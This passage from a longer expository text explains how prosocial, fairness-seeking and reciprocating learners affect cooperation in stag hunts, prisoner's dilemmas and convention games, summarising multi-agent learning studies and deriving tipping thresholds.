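People also respond to the threshold. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) describes laboratory stag hunts in which the safe payoff varies, and cites experiments in which people chose stag more often when a wider range of beliefs justified it. At the safe payoff that Duffy and Feltovich used in 2002, a player must be 75 per cent sure that its partner will choose stag to do better by choosing stag too, as in the game with g = −2.

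### One prosocial learner in a pair

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's analysis, each learner starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, takes the better action given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both learners start above their thresholds, they both hunt, which confirms their beliefs, so they keep hunting. If both start below, they always forage. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on how quickly each updates.

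If all pairs of starting beliefs are equally likely and g is −2, the outcomes divide as follows.

| Pair | Certain to hunt | Depends on speed of learning | Certain to forage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| One selfish, one prosocial | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Two prosocial learners | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Suppose both learners start out believing that the other will hunt with probability 60 per cent. Two selfish learners will both forage from the start. If one of them is prosocial, it hunts, and its selfish partner's belief rises towards the 75 per cent at which the partner would start hunting. The prosocial learner's own belief falls towards the 37.5 per cent at which it would give up. The selfish learner's belief has less far to move, so if both beliefs move at the same speed, it starts hunting before the prosocial one gives up. The prosocial learner earns 3 less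 than it would by foraging in each round it hunts alone, and 1 more in each later round of joint hunting, so three joint rounds make up for each round alone. It can therefore end up earning more than it would have by being selfish.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a general version for two-player games in which joint hunting pays the most, lone hunting pays the least, and foraging beside a lone hunter pays at least as much as joint foraging. In all such games, the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting widens as either player gives more weight to the other's payoff. If one player's weight is high enough, it hunts whatever it expects, and its partner learns to hunt too. That weight is

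(m − g) / (c − g)

where m is the payoff from joint foraging and c is the payoff from foraging beside a lone hunter. The result extends to symmetric games with more actions if every pair of actions forms a stag hunt.

In the version with payoffs of 2, 1 and g, c equals m, so the required weight is 1. Only an agent that ignores its own payoff entirely is certain to lead its partner to hunt. An agent that weights both players' payoffs equally makes joint hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It would hunt unconditionally only if a hunter and a forager together earned at least as much as two foragers, which never happens here.

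The theorem also requires a partner that learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a selfish agent does better if the partner does not adapt enough, and that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in other social dilemmas.

### From matrix games to pixels

To test the theory, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it has earned more reward. They varied g and compared pairs with zero, one and two prosocial agents, where a prosocial agent weighted its own and its partner's rewards equally. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging when the penalty for hunting alone was high. One prosocial agent made joint hunting more likely, and did almost as well as two. In the table above, two prosocial learners do clearly better than one, so the near-tie here probably depends on how policy gradient resolves the contested starting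 points.

One prosocial agent had much less influence in larger groups, and made little difference in groups of five where everyone played with everyone else. If it always hunts, each of the others has only one hunter among four neighbours, or 25 per cent, far below the selfish threshold of 75 per cent at g = −2. When the five formed a star, with one agent in the centre and the others linked only to it, a prosocial agent in the centre greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. The central agent is each outer agent's only neighbour, so if it hunts, 100 per cent of that agent's neighbours are hunters.

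The weak-link game was harder still. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Effort reduces a player's own payoff, while the benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the return on effort was high, groups coordinated poorly on the best outcome.

The same study also used games in which agents had to learn how to hunt. Two agents moved around a five-by-five board, and neural networks chose their moves based on an image of the board. In the grid-world stag hunt, an agent earned 1 for touching a plant. Each agent earned 5 if they reached the stag together, but an agent that reached it alone lost g. In the game called Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2. Training in these two games ran for 200,000 episodes.

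A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the grid-world stag hunt. In Harvest, agents moving at random often come across mature plants, so they soon learn that waiting earns more reward. In the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so an agent that is still exploring usually meets it alone and gets gored, and even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to keep its partner from being gored.

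The other games rewarded agents for keeping up a joint streak and, when one agent broke it, punished its partner. In one, an adapted version of the Atari game *Pong*, agents learned from the screen over 380,000 games. Each hit gave both players a reward of 1, and when one player missed the ball, the other received a penalty that grew with the length of the rally. Prosocial preferences raised payoffs here too.

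These 2017 results came from small networks, and later work shows how much they depend on the environment. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained selfish pairs on eight variants of the five-by-five stag hunt, with rewards of 25 for hunting together, 2 for foraging and −1 for hunting alone. In three of the four variants where the stag moved at random, the agents settled on foraging, even with longer training and different settings. When Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for foraging during the first half of training, the agents learned to hunt and kept hunting at least part of the time after the reward returned.

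Yasir and colleagues then paired trained hunters with trained foragers and measured what each earned. With these payoffs, hunting is the better choice if a partner hunts more than 10 to 19 per cent of the time, depending on the variant. They describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one that is best for the wider range of beliefs about the partner, but their payoffs make hunting risk-dominant by a wide margin. The agents foraged because they had not yet learned to hunt together, so a threshold calculated from trained policies does not predict what untrained agents will do.

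### Learners that anticipate one another

An agent can also draw its partner towards hunting without caring about the partner. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) compared two kinds of selfish learner in the stag hunt, one using ordinary policy gradient and one using a method that takes into account how an agent's behaviour affects its partner's learning. From a 21 by 21 grid of starting policies, the first kind reached joint hunting in 27.0 per cent of cases and the second in 42.6 per cent.

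Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to populations of 200,000 agents, each of which meets a random partner every round. They compared naive learners with learners that use "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA). When agents started with a roughly even chance of hunting, a population of naive learners ended up foraging and a population of LOLA learners ended up hunting.

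An earlier version of the paper, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, also mixed LOLA and naive learners. With payoffs of 1.8 for joint hunting, 1 for foraging and 0 for lone hunting, LOLA learners had to make up more than 86 per cent of the population to bring everyone to hunting, even though the population started only about six percentage points short of the naive learners' threshold. A naive learner hunts in this game if more than 56 per cent of others do. With a payoff of 2 for joint hunting, that threshold is exactly 50 per cent, and no LOLA learners were needed.

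A single agent has much less influence here than in a pair, because its partner changes every round and its effect on others' learning is spread over the whole population. The simulation also keeps each agent's learning rule fixed, so it does not show whether LOLA learners would spread by earning more. The learning rule also affects how much the starting point matters. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), which simulated populations of 1,000 agents, found that Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and sometimes try the inferior one, were less sensitive to it.

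### How selfish types accumulate unnoticed

Selection between selfish and prosocial types works differently in pairs than in large populations. If partners stay together while they learn, a prosocial agent shares in the cooperation it brings about. A pair with one prosocial agent does almost as well as a pair with two, so selfish agents earn nearly as much with prosocial partners as prosocial agents do (a_SP is close to a_PP). Selection against selfish agents is therefore weak when they are rare. Two selfish agents do much worse together, so prosocial agents can easily return to a selfish population.

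In a large population with random partners, prosocial agents have no such advantage. A selfish learner takes whichever action has the higher payoff given how many others hunt, so a prosocial learner facing the same population can match its payoff but not exceed it. While everyone hunts, both types get a payoff of 2, so the four entries of the meta-game are equal. The selfish share s then stays constant under the replicator equation, and only chance or new arrivals can change it.

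Chance alone can change the selfish share considerably. Without selection, a selfish share of 5 per cent has a one-in-five chance of drifting to 25 per cent before it disappears. Drift is slower in larger populations. If each agent copies the type of a random member of the previous generation, a share of 5 per cent typically moves by about 2 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, and by 0.05 points in a population of 200,000. In very large populations, a steady inflow of new selfish agents would matter more than drift.

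The group's return stays at 2 per agent throughout, so nobody watching returns would notice a change. But the population responds differently to shocks, such as a bad season that makes many agents forage for a while. The table below follows from the two thresholds for g = −2, assuming both types adjust at the same speed.

| Share still hunting after the shock | Selfish share below 25% | Selfish share 25% to 62.5% | Selfish share above 62.5% |
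|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | All hunt again | All hunt again | All hunt again |
| 37.5% to 75% | All hunt again | Only prosocial agents hunt | All forage |
| Below 37.5% | All forage | All forage | All forage |

After a shock that leaves 60 per cent of the population hunting, selfish agents prefer to forage and prosocial agents prefer to hunt, so the share of hunters moves towards the prosocial share. If 90 per cent of the population is prosocial, the share of hunters soon passes 75 per cent and the selfish agents start hunting again. If the prosocial share has fallen to 30 per cent, the same shock ends cooperation, because the share of hunters drops below 37.5 per cent and everyone stops hunting.

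Between these cases, selection favours selfish agents. When they make up 40 per cent of the population, they forage and earn 1, while prosocial agents hunt and earn 0.4 on average. The selfish share therefore grows until it reaches 62.5 per cent, when the prosocial agents stop hunting too. The population's average earnings are 0.44 just before that point and 1 once everyone forages. Both types then earn the same again, so the selfish share stops growing while more than a third of the population is still prosocial.

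Those prosocial agents cannot restore hunting by themselves. A burst of hunting that reaches 40 per cent of the population is enough only if prosocial agents have meanwhile drifted above 75 per cent. Otherwise, the burst must reach more than 75 per cent.

No experiment seems to have tested this whole sequence, but there is related evidence for parts of it. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained pairs of learners with different levels of risk aversion on a stag hunt that unfolds over time. The less cautious pairs learned to hunt and earned a joint return of about 60, against about 20 for the cautious pairs. When the experimenters made a partner behave erratically, the hunters' returns fell sharply and the foragers' barely changed.

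The closest theory is in Sandholm's *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (2000). Players in his model have individual biases towards one action or the other. They adjust their behaviour quickly, while selection slowly changes the distribution of biases according to material payoffs. He proves that in coordination games a gradual change in preferences can make a stable pattern of behaviour vanish, so that many players switch at once. However, the slow change in his model comes from selection, which has nothing to act on while everyone hunts. In the derivation above, joint hunting also remains an equilibrium even if everyone is selfish, and only its resistance to shocks declines. Sandholm connects his model to Timur Kuran's work on the revolutions in Iran in 1978–79 and Eastern Europe in 1989, where small outside shifts in preferences set off sudden changes, a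 process closer to drift.

The calculation assumes that selfish agents will hunt again if enough others do. Agents that always forage do more damage. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, add fixed shares of committed hunters and committed foragers to a population of agents that respond to payoffs. With a threshold of 75 per cent, committed foragers make joint hunting permanently unreachable once they exceed 25 per cent of the population, whereas committed hunters must exceed 75 per cent to guarantee that everyone else hunts. A smaller group of committed hunters still brings the population nearer the threshold, and the expected wait for random fluctuations to carry it across falls exponentially as the group grows.

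Huang and colleagues also simulated hunters on a 20-by-20 grid and varied how many had to reach a stag together. When two were enough, committed hunters, which always pursued stags, lowered the group's return because the others could coordinate without them. When five or six were needed, each additional committed hunter helped. When seven or more were needed, a few made no difference, but a critical mass improved the outcome.

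### Conventions, where nobody is exploited

A mismatch in the stag hunt hurts only the player who hunts stag, whereas a mismatch in a pure convention, such as which word to use for something, hurts both players equally. All pure conventions are also equally good once everyone has adopted them, so a minority that refuses to adapt can change the convention without leaving anyone worse off in the end.

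In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how large such a minority must be in populations of language-model agents. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a word, and both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent sees a record of its last three interactions. Once the agents have settled on a word, committed agents that always use a different one join the population. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) had used a similar test, which counted a convention as overturned if, after the committed agents arrived, 95 per cent of recent interactions succeeded.

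An agent that knew everyone's choices would switch only if more than half the population used the new word. But an agent that remembers only its last three interactions will sometimes see the minority's word more often than the majority's. If ordinary agents copied the word that most of their last three partners had used, a committed minority of just over one ninth would flip a large population, because each agent that switches makes the new word more common and so leads others to switch.

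Flint and colleagues found a less simple pattern in language models, whose thresholds differ widely between pairs of words. In populations running a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. One word replaced another without any committed agents, and no number of them could reverse the change. Experiments with people have found a threshold of 25 per cent, and theoretical models predict one between 10 and 40 per cent.

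Every word gives the same payoff, so these differences come from the models' own tendency to favour some words over others as they interact. In the stag hunt with g = −2, by contrast, the payoffs alone make it three times as hard for committed agents to establish hunting as to destroy it.

A population that resists a direct change to a new word may still adopt it by way of an intermediate word. Flint and colleagues found cases where this indirect route needed fewer committed agents than the direct one, but they were rare. Of the routes through a single intermediate word, fewer than 10 per cent needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

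While a convention is changing, the average payoff falls because players often choose different words. It drops from 100 to 25 when half of the choices are the new word, and returns to 100 once the change is complete. A population that tips from hunting to foraging never regains its earlier payoff, because foraging yields less even when everyone does it. Flint and colleagues tested only words of equal value, so their thresholds do not show how many committed foragers it would take to tip language models that have learned to hunt.

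## Repeated prisoner's dilemma: selfish learning against learning for fairness and efficiency

A selfish learner in a stag hunt cooperates if it expects its partner to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating benefits a selfish learner only if it plays the same partner repeatedly and that partner reciprocates. McAvoy and colleagues simulated how often selfish learners learn to cooperate in this way, and what changes when one of the two learns to increase fairness and the pair's total payoff.

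Their main example is the donation game, the giving game described earlier, in which a player can give up 1 point to give its partner 2. After each round the game continues with probability 0.999, so it lasts about 1,000 rounds on average.

### Two ways of learning

The players use memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (both players cooperated, only the player did, only the partner did, or neither did). A player whose five probabilities are all zero always defects. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is another memory-one strategy.

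Players start with random strategies. At each learning step, one player considers a randomly altered version of its strategy, in which each probability may differ from its current value by up to 0.1. The player switches only if the altered strategy would serve its aim better against the partner's current strategy.

A selfish learner accepts a change if it raises its own payoff. The fair-minded learners mentioned earlier follow a rule called "fairness-mediated team learning" (FMTL), which picks one of its two aims at each step. With probability w, the learner accepts a change only if it raises the pair's total payoff. Otherwise it accepts a change only if it narrows the gap between the two payoffs. The probability depends on the current gap:

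w = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and McAvoy and colleagues use 0.1 for the donation game. When the players earn the same, w is 1 and the learner optimizes only for the total. When their payoffs differ by 0.1, w is 0.61. When they differ by 0.3, w is 0.01 and the learner optimizes almost entirely for fairness.

### Why selfish pairs end in defection

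From 100,000 random starting points, about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation and nearly all the rest in defection. When one learner in the pair used FMTL, more than 99 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation.

A simplified calculation shows why selfish pairs so often fail to cooperate. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x after the learner cooperates and y after it defects. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by x − y, so the learner gains only if x − y is above one half. If x and y were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, only one partner in eight would meet this condition. With any other partner, a selfish learner reduces its cooperation, and its partner is usually doing the same. Once both always defect, neither gains by cooperating a little more, so two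 selfish learners never leave that state.

In general the threshold is the cost of giving divided by the benefit, so it falls as the benefit grows. Two selfish learners cooperate reliably when the benefit is many times the cost, but a pair with one FMTL learner cooperates even when the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost.

### How one learner leads its partner out

McAvoy and colleagues also started pairs from mutual defection, and pairs with one FMTL learner almost always escaped. The process has several stages.

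1. Both players earn nothing, so the gap is zero and the FMTL learner looks for changes that raise the total. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to it (the giver loses 1 and the partner gains 2), so the learner starts to cooperate occasionally. The selfish partner keeps defecting, since nothing yet rewards it for doing otherwise.

2. Each gift widens the gap by 3. If the learner gives in a tenth of all rounds, the gap is already 0.3 and fairness takes over. The learner then accepts changes that make it give less often to a partner that has just defected.

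3. The probabilities of cooperating after the partner has cooperated have no effect on anyone's payoff at this stage, because the partner never cooperates. They change anyway, since each altered strategy shifts all the probabilities together. Starting from zero, they can only move up at first.

4. Eventually the learner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The partner can now earn more by cooperating, and its own selfish rule leads it to do so.

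5. The partner's cooperation narrows the gap, which turns the FMTL learner's attention back to the total. It becomes more cooperative, and so does its partner. In most runs both end up cooperating with certainty after any round of mutual cooperation.

The FMTL learner earns a negative payoff in the early stages, while its partner profits from the gifts. Two selfish players would have rejected the same sequence of proposed changes.

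The rule needs both of its parts, maximising the total payoff and equalising payoffs. A learner that only maximises the total tends to cooperate unconditionally, and in most runs a selfish partner exploits it, so selfish agents would take over a population of such learners. A learner that only seeks equal payoffs gets them, but they are often low, because mutual defection also gives both players the same payoff. A learner that seeks equal payoffs and maximises its own payoff instead of the total does no better, and pairs of these learners mostly behave like two selfish learners.

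### The learning horizon moves the threshold

Which rule spreads depends on how many learning steps the players complete before selection acts. McAvoy and colleagues call this number the learning horizon.

Below about 20 steps, selfish learning takes over from any mixed starting population. In this range, FMTL learners earn more with each other than selfish learners do, but a selfish learner earns more than an FMTL learner against either kind of partner. Between about 20 and 60 steps, the dynamics are bistable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. Beyond about 60 steps, FMTL takes over from any mixed start.

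In the bistable range, the formula shows the selection threshold rising from a selfish share of zero to one as the horizon lengthens. The threshold is zero at about 20 steps, so even a small selfish minority can take over. At that horizon, FMTL learners begin to earn more with one another than a selfish intruder earns with them. The threshold reaches one at about 60 steps, when an FMTL learner with a selfish partner begins to earn as much as a selfish learner does with another selfish learner.

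At very long horizons the four entries are easy to approximate. Almost every pair that includes an FMTL learner earns 1 each, and two selfish learners earn about 0.06 on average. At a selfish share of s,

payoff of an FMTL learner ≈ 1

payoff of a selfish learner ≈ 1 − 0.94s

average return ≈ 1 − 0.94s²

The group's return hardly falls while selfish learners are rare, because only meetings between two of them give low returns. It is 0.99 at a selfish share of 10 per cent, 0.77 at 50 per cent and 0.24 at 90 per cent, with no sudden drop. FMTL learners can also recover after a selfish takeover. In the simulated populations they spread from a share of 0.001, and with these approximate payoffs they take about 8 time units to reach one half.

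Removing the last selfish learners takes much longer. Their disadvantage shrinks as their share falls, because a rare selfish learner nearly always has an FMTL partner and earns what everyone else earns. Their share takes about 109 time units to fall from one half to 1 per cent. If new selfish learners kept arriving at a rate of 0.1 per cent of the population per time unit, their share would settle at about 3 per cent. The fixed pairs in the stag hunt produced a similar near-tie in earnings for the same reason.

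When agents interact only with their neighbours, a rare selfish learner no longer ties with the FMTL learners around it but falls behind them. McAvoy and colleagues apply a formula by Ohtsuki and Nowak for networks in which each agent has a fixed number of neighbours and vacant places go to a neighbour's type, with more successful neighbours slightly favoured. With four neighbours each, FMTL leads by about 0.47. Selfish learners do badly when clustered together, whereas FMTL learners do well, so the selfish type can no longer rely on being surrounded by cooperators. FMTL may also need a shorter learning horizon to win on such networks.

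### Games in which selfish learning holds out

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the exercise in other two-player games. The table gives the share of runs that reached an approximately efficient outcome, meaning that the pair's total payoff was close to the highest possible. Payoffs are listed for mutual cooperation, a lone cooperator, a lone defector and mutual defection, in that order.

| Game | Payoffs | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one FMTL |
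|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, lone cooperation is wasteful | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, lone cooperation is wasteful | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | over 99% | over 99% |
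| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the first six games, FMTL wins from any mixed starting population if the learning horizon is long enough. In the wasteful prisoner's dilemma, pairs that include an FMTL learner still mostly fail, but FMTL wins because selfish pairs fail more often. That game needs a longer horizon, of about 100 steps.

The escape described above can fail in the two "wasteful" games. In these games, a cooperator and a defector together earn less than two defectors, so an FMTL learner facing a constant defector would lower the total by cooperating and never starts. McAvoy and colleagues prove that mutual defection can then be stable even if both players value efficiency. The equal-weight prosocial learner in the stag hunt faced the same obstacle. FMTL still helps in the wasteful games because it makes pairs that start from random strategies less likely to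 fall into defection.

Selfish learning survives in the last two games. In the hero game, two players do best by choosing different actions, but one of them gets 3 and the other 2. Selfish pairs usually settle into fixed roles, so the same player always gets 3, while FMTL learners take turns. Both arrangements earn 2.5 on average, and the replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so FMTL has no advantage that would let it spread. FMTL learners also take longer to settle into taking turns, which favors selfish learning at shorter horizons.

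The snowdrift game in which taking turns is best works the same way, with larger stakes. Two selfish learners often end with one cooperating in every round and earning 0 while the other defects and earns 9. Their average is 4.5, which is also what each player earns when two players take turns. An FMTL learner occasionally settles on mutual cooperation instead, which earns each player 3, so its average is very slightly lower. At long horizons the contest becomes bistable but nearly neutral. Only 22 per cent of selfish pairs in this game end with roughly equal payoffs, against more than 99 per cent of pairs with an FMTL learner. That difference would matter if an agent needed some minimum payoff to survive, but it has no effect under selection on average payoffs.

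Selfish learning therefore lasts where selfish pairs already earn the highest possible joint payoff, and FMTL spreads where they earn less. FMTL can spread even when the players have no conflict of interest. In one game McAvoy and colleagues tested, cooperating is always the better choice, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1, but taking turns would give each 1.25. More than 99 per cent of selfish pairs settled at 1, while more than 99 per cent of pairs with an FMTL learner reached 1.25.

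### How far the result reaches

An FMTL learner has to judge whether a change would raise the total payoff or narrow the gap between the players, so it needs some knowledge of its partner's payoff. McAvoy and colleagues point out that it only needs to know the direction of the change. In the donation game, a player can infer its partner's earnings from the moves. Where earnings are private, a partner that appeared poorer than it was could keep an FMTL learner giving. The simulations do not cover that case.

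The comparison also slightly favoured FMTL. For each game, McAvoy and colleagues tried 100 values of σ against a selfish learner and generally kept the one that earned FMTL the most, whereas selfish learning has no such setting to tune. Using σ = 0.25 for all the main examples gave similar but less good results. When the players' gifts are worth different amounts, equal payoffs are no longer the right measure of fairness. With gifts worth 2 and 5, the learner reached the best outcome in over 99 per cent of runs only with a modified rule, which compares each player's payoff with what that player would earn if the two swapped strategies.

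The instability of selfish learning does not by itself mean that a fair type will replace it, because FMTL is only one possible rival. McAvoy and colleagues constructed a rule whose user tries to earn at least twice as much as its partner, and raises their combined payoff only once it does. Against a selfish learner in the donation game, this rule earned 1.18 a round and its partner earned 0.59. A few agents using it could therefore also invade a selfish population whose members earn 0.06 from one another. A population of these agents might do poorly, since two players cannot both earn twice as much as the other, but McAvoy and colleagues did not report how the agents fare together or against FMTL.

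The most demanding condition is the learning time required. Each learning step follows a whole repeated game, so taken literally, 60 steps mean about 60,000 rounds with the same partner before selection acts. If agents change their learning rules about as fast as their strategies, selfish learning wins.

The result also concerns pairs, whereas in a larger group each member has less influence on the others, and withdrawing cooperation punishes cooperators along with the defector. McAvoy and colleagues acknowledge earlier work finding that selfish learning describes people's behaviour reasonably well in linear multiplayer games, such as the public-goods game.

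To see whether people learn selfishly in pairs, they re-analysed an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without knowing what their opponent was. Participants could earn the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they met. The programs divided the gains differently. A strongly generous program bore most of the loss whenever cooperation was incomplete, while a strongly extortionate one took three times the participant's share of the gain from cooperation.

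Participants cooperated in 31 per cent of the first three rounds against either program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time against the generous program but only 33 per cent against the extortionate one. A purely selfish learner would have learned to cooperate with both. The difference disappeared when participants knew that their opponent was a computer.

McAvoy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish person who believed the opponent could learn might also have refused to cooperate, hoping for better terms, and would also have stopped refusing once told that the opponent was a machine. The result is evidence against the view that people simply seek the highest payoff while treating the opponent as fixed, but it does not show that they follow FMTL.

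### Selfish learners that change partners

FMTL has an advantage because selfish learners do badly with each other, which depends on their staying in fixed pairs. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, compared fixed pairs with random matching in populations of 1,000 selfish learners. In each encounter, two players played a repeated prisoner's dilemma averaging 10,000 rounds, then each adjusted their memory-one strategy slightly in the direction that would have raised their own payoff. Each player got 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one cooperated, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

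When selfish learners played in fixed pairs, their average payoff settled just above 1. When they drew a new partner for every encounter, it fell at first but then climbed to 3, the highest average possible.

The population can move from defection to cooperation because a few players happen to begin close to tit-for-tat. Early on, most partners do not reward cooperation, so nearly everyone drifts towards defection. The near-reciprocators cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, so a selfish learner that meets one has a reason to cooperate more. Once most of the population defects, the near-reciprocators gain by becoming more cooperative and somewhat more forgiving, which makes cooperation worthwhile for others. In a simplified version with an infinite population, most players were defecting after 400 learning steps, players were leaving defection after 3,000, and most were reciprocating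 with some forgiveness after 10,000. A fixed pair lacks this route to cooperation because neither player meets anyone else.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's learners are matched at random, but each game lasts thousands of rounds, so a partner can reward or punish them. In Bouteiller and colleagues' stag-hunt populations, where agents met a new partner every round, naive learners ended up foraging. The starting population must also be varied enough, since one in which everyone always defects never recovers. Groups that mix only among themselves may also be too small, and McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found no simple minimum size.

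Random matching also reverses the result in the hero game. Selfish learners in fixed pairs do nearly as well as possible because each pair can settle on who takes which role. When partners keep changing, players often meet others who have learned the same role, and the population has difficulty reaching or holding a high average payoff. In prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts where lone cooperation is wasteful, selfish learners don't reliably reach the maximum with either fixed or changing partners.

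These findings weaken the case against selfish learning. If selfish learners with changing partners already earn the maximum from one another, a rare FMTL learner cannot earn more by cooperating, and selection between the two types should be close to neutral, as it is for fixed pairs in the hero game. Early selection, while most of the population is defecting, could still favour FMTL. Neither study tested the two types together in a population with changing partners.

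The nearest test is a simulation by McAvoy and colleagues in which 100 agents imitated each other instead of learning individually. Selfish agents copied strategies that earned more, and FMTL agents copied those that raised the total payoff or reduced inequality. All-selfish populations earned low payoffs. Adding FMTL agents raised both types' payoffs, and a selfish agent would always have gained by switching to FMTL. Imitation also makes the types harder to tell apart, since a selfish agent can copy a strategy shaped by an FMTL agent's preferences, and their payoffs moved closely together.

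### Many moral types and a choice of partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed more types and let agents choose whom to play. Each population had 16 agents that learned by deep reinforcement learning, using neural networks to estimate the long-run value of each choice. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what the others had done last, picked a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

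Selfish agents learned from these payoffs. The four prosocial types learned from other rewards:

- Utilitarian agents received the sum of both players' payoffs.
- Equality agents received more the closer the two payoffs were.
- Kindness agents received a reward whenever they cooperated.
- Norm-following agents paid a penalty for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperative.

Four antisocial types had the opposite rewards. Every population contained eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

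Two of the prosocial types match the halves of FMTL, and they failed in similar ways. With a utilitarian majority, about 70 per cent of all moves were cooperative, but the lone selfish agent learned to defect and cooperated only 10 per cent of the time by the second half of training. Equality agents cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time even when they were the majority, and reached equal payoffs as often through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation. Even so, only an equality majority kept a selfish agent cooperating at a substantial rate, close to 40 per cent.

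Partner choice exposed the norm-following agents to defectors, though it might have helped prosocial types avoid them. Norm-followers were penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, and the surest way to avoid the penalty was to choose partners that had just defected. They therefore sought out the most aggressive agents and cooperated with them. They were exploited by these and other agents, and earned less from the game than any other type, even though they often did well on their own moral reward. Antisocial agents earned especially high payoffs when norm-followers were the majority.

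Prosocial types generally earned less material payoff than selfish and antisocial ones. If material payoff had decided which types spread, the prosocial types would mostly have become less common. However, Tennant and colleagues kept the mix of types fixed, so they did not observe an invasion. Their totals also cover all of training, including the early period when FMTL also earns less than a selfish partner. Each type appeared either once or eight times, alongside seven or more agents of other types, and these are too few compositions to locate a threshold.

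An agent in this setting also has less opportunity to teach. It knows only its partner's latest move, which the partner may have made against someone else, and either of them may switch partners after one round. If the agent makes a selfish partner more cooperative, the benefit may go to whoever that partner plays next, whereas an FMTL learner in a fixed pair benefits for the rest of the game. A rule that penalised defecting against cooperators and also rewarded choosing cooperators as partners would remove the norm-followers' reason to seek out defectors. Tennant and colleagues leave rewards that combine moral and selfish aims to later work.

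## Selfish, altruistic and reciprocating types: how cooperation collapses and returns

FMTL learners can spread from a starting share of one in a thousand because they teach selfish partners to cooperate, but this works only on partners that learn. If every agent has a fixed strategy, cooperation can both collapse and return only in a population with at least three types. The classic three are altruists, who always cooperate, reciprocators, who play tit-for-tat, and selfish agents, who always defect. The selfish agents in this model do not adapt during a game. If they did, they would soon find that cooperating with a reciprocator earns them more than defecting.

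Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of the donation game, where each gift costs 1 and is now worth 3. Their total earnings are as follows.

| Earnings of | With an altruist | With a reciprocator | With a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Reciprocator | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Selfish agent | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Altruists can neither resist selfish agents nor spread among them, so cooperation in a population of these two types collapses and never recovers. Reciprocators resist selfish agents because they earn 20 against each other, while a selfish agent earns only 3 against them. But a few reciprocators cannot spread among selfish agents, because they earn −1 against selfish agents, who earn 0 against each other. A population that starts with nearly all reciprocators or nearly all selfish agents therefore stays close to that state.

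### How many reciprocators it takes

Let y be the share of reciprocators in a population that otherwise consists of selfish agents, with m rounds, benefit b and cost c. A reciprocator earns m(b − c) from another reciprocator and loses c to a selfish agent, which earns b from that meeting. The two types earn the same when

m(b − c)y − c(1 − y) = by

and solving for y gives

y = c / [(m − 1)(b − c)]

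With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 10, this is 1/18, or 5.6 per cent, which puts the selection threshold at a selfish share of 94.4 per cent. Reciprocators lose only 1 when they meet a selfish agent and gain 20 when they meet each other, so they need to meet each other only occasionally. The share of reciprocators needed falls sharply as partners stay together longer, from 50 per cent with two rounds to 25 per cent with three and about 0.5 per cent with a hundred. With one round, no share is enough. Reciprocators must also recognise a partner from one round to the next, or they cannot tell whom to repay.

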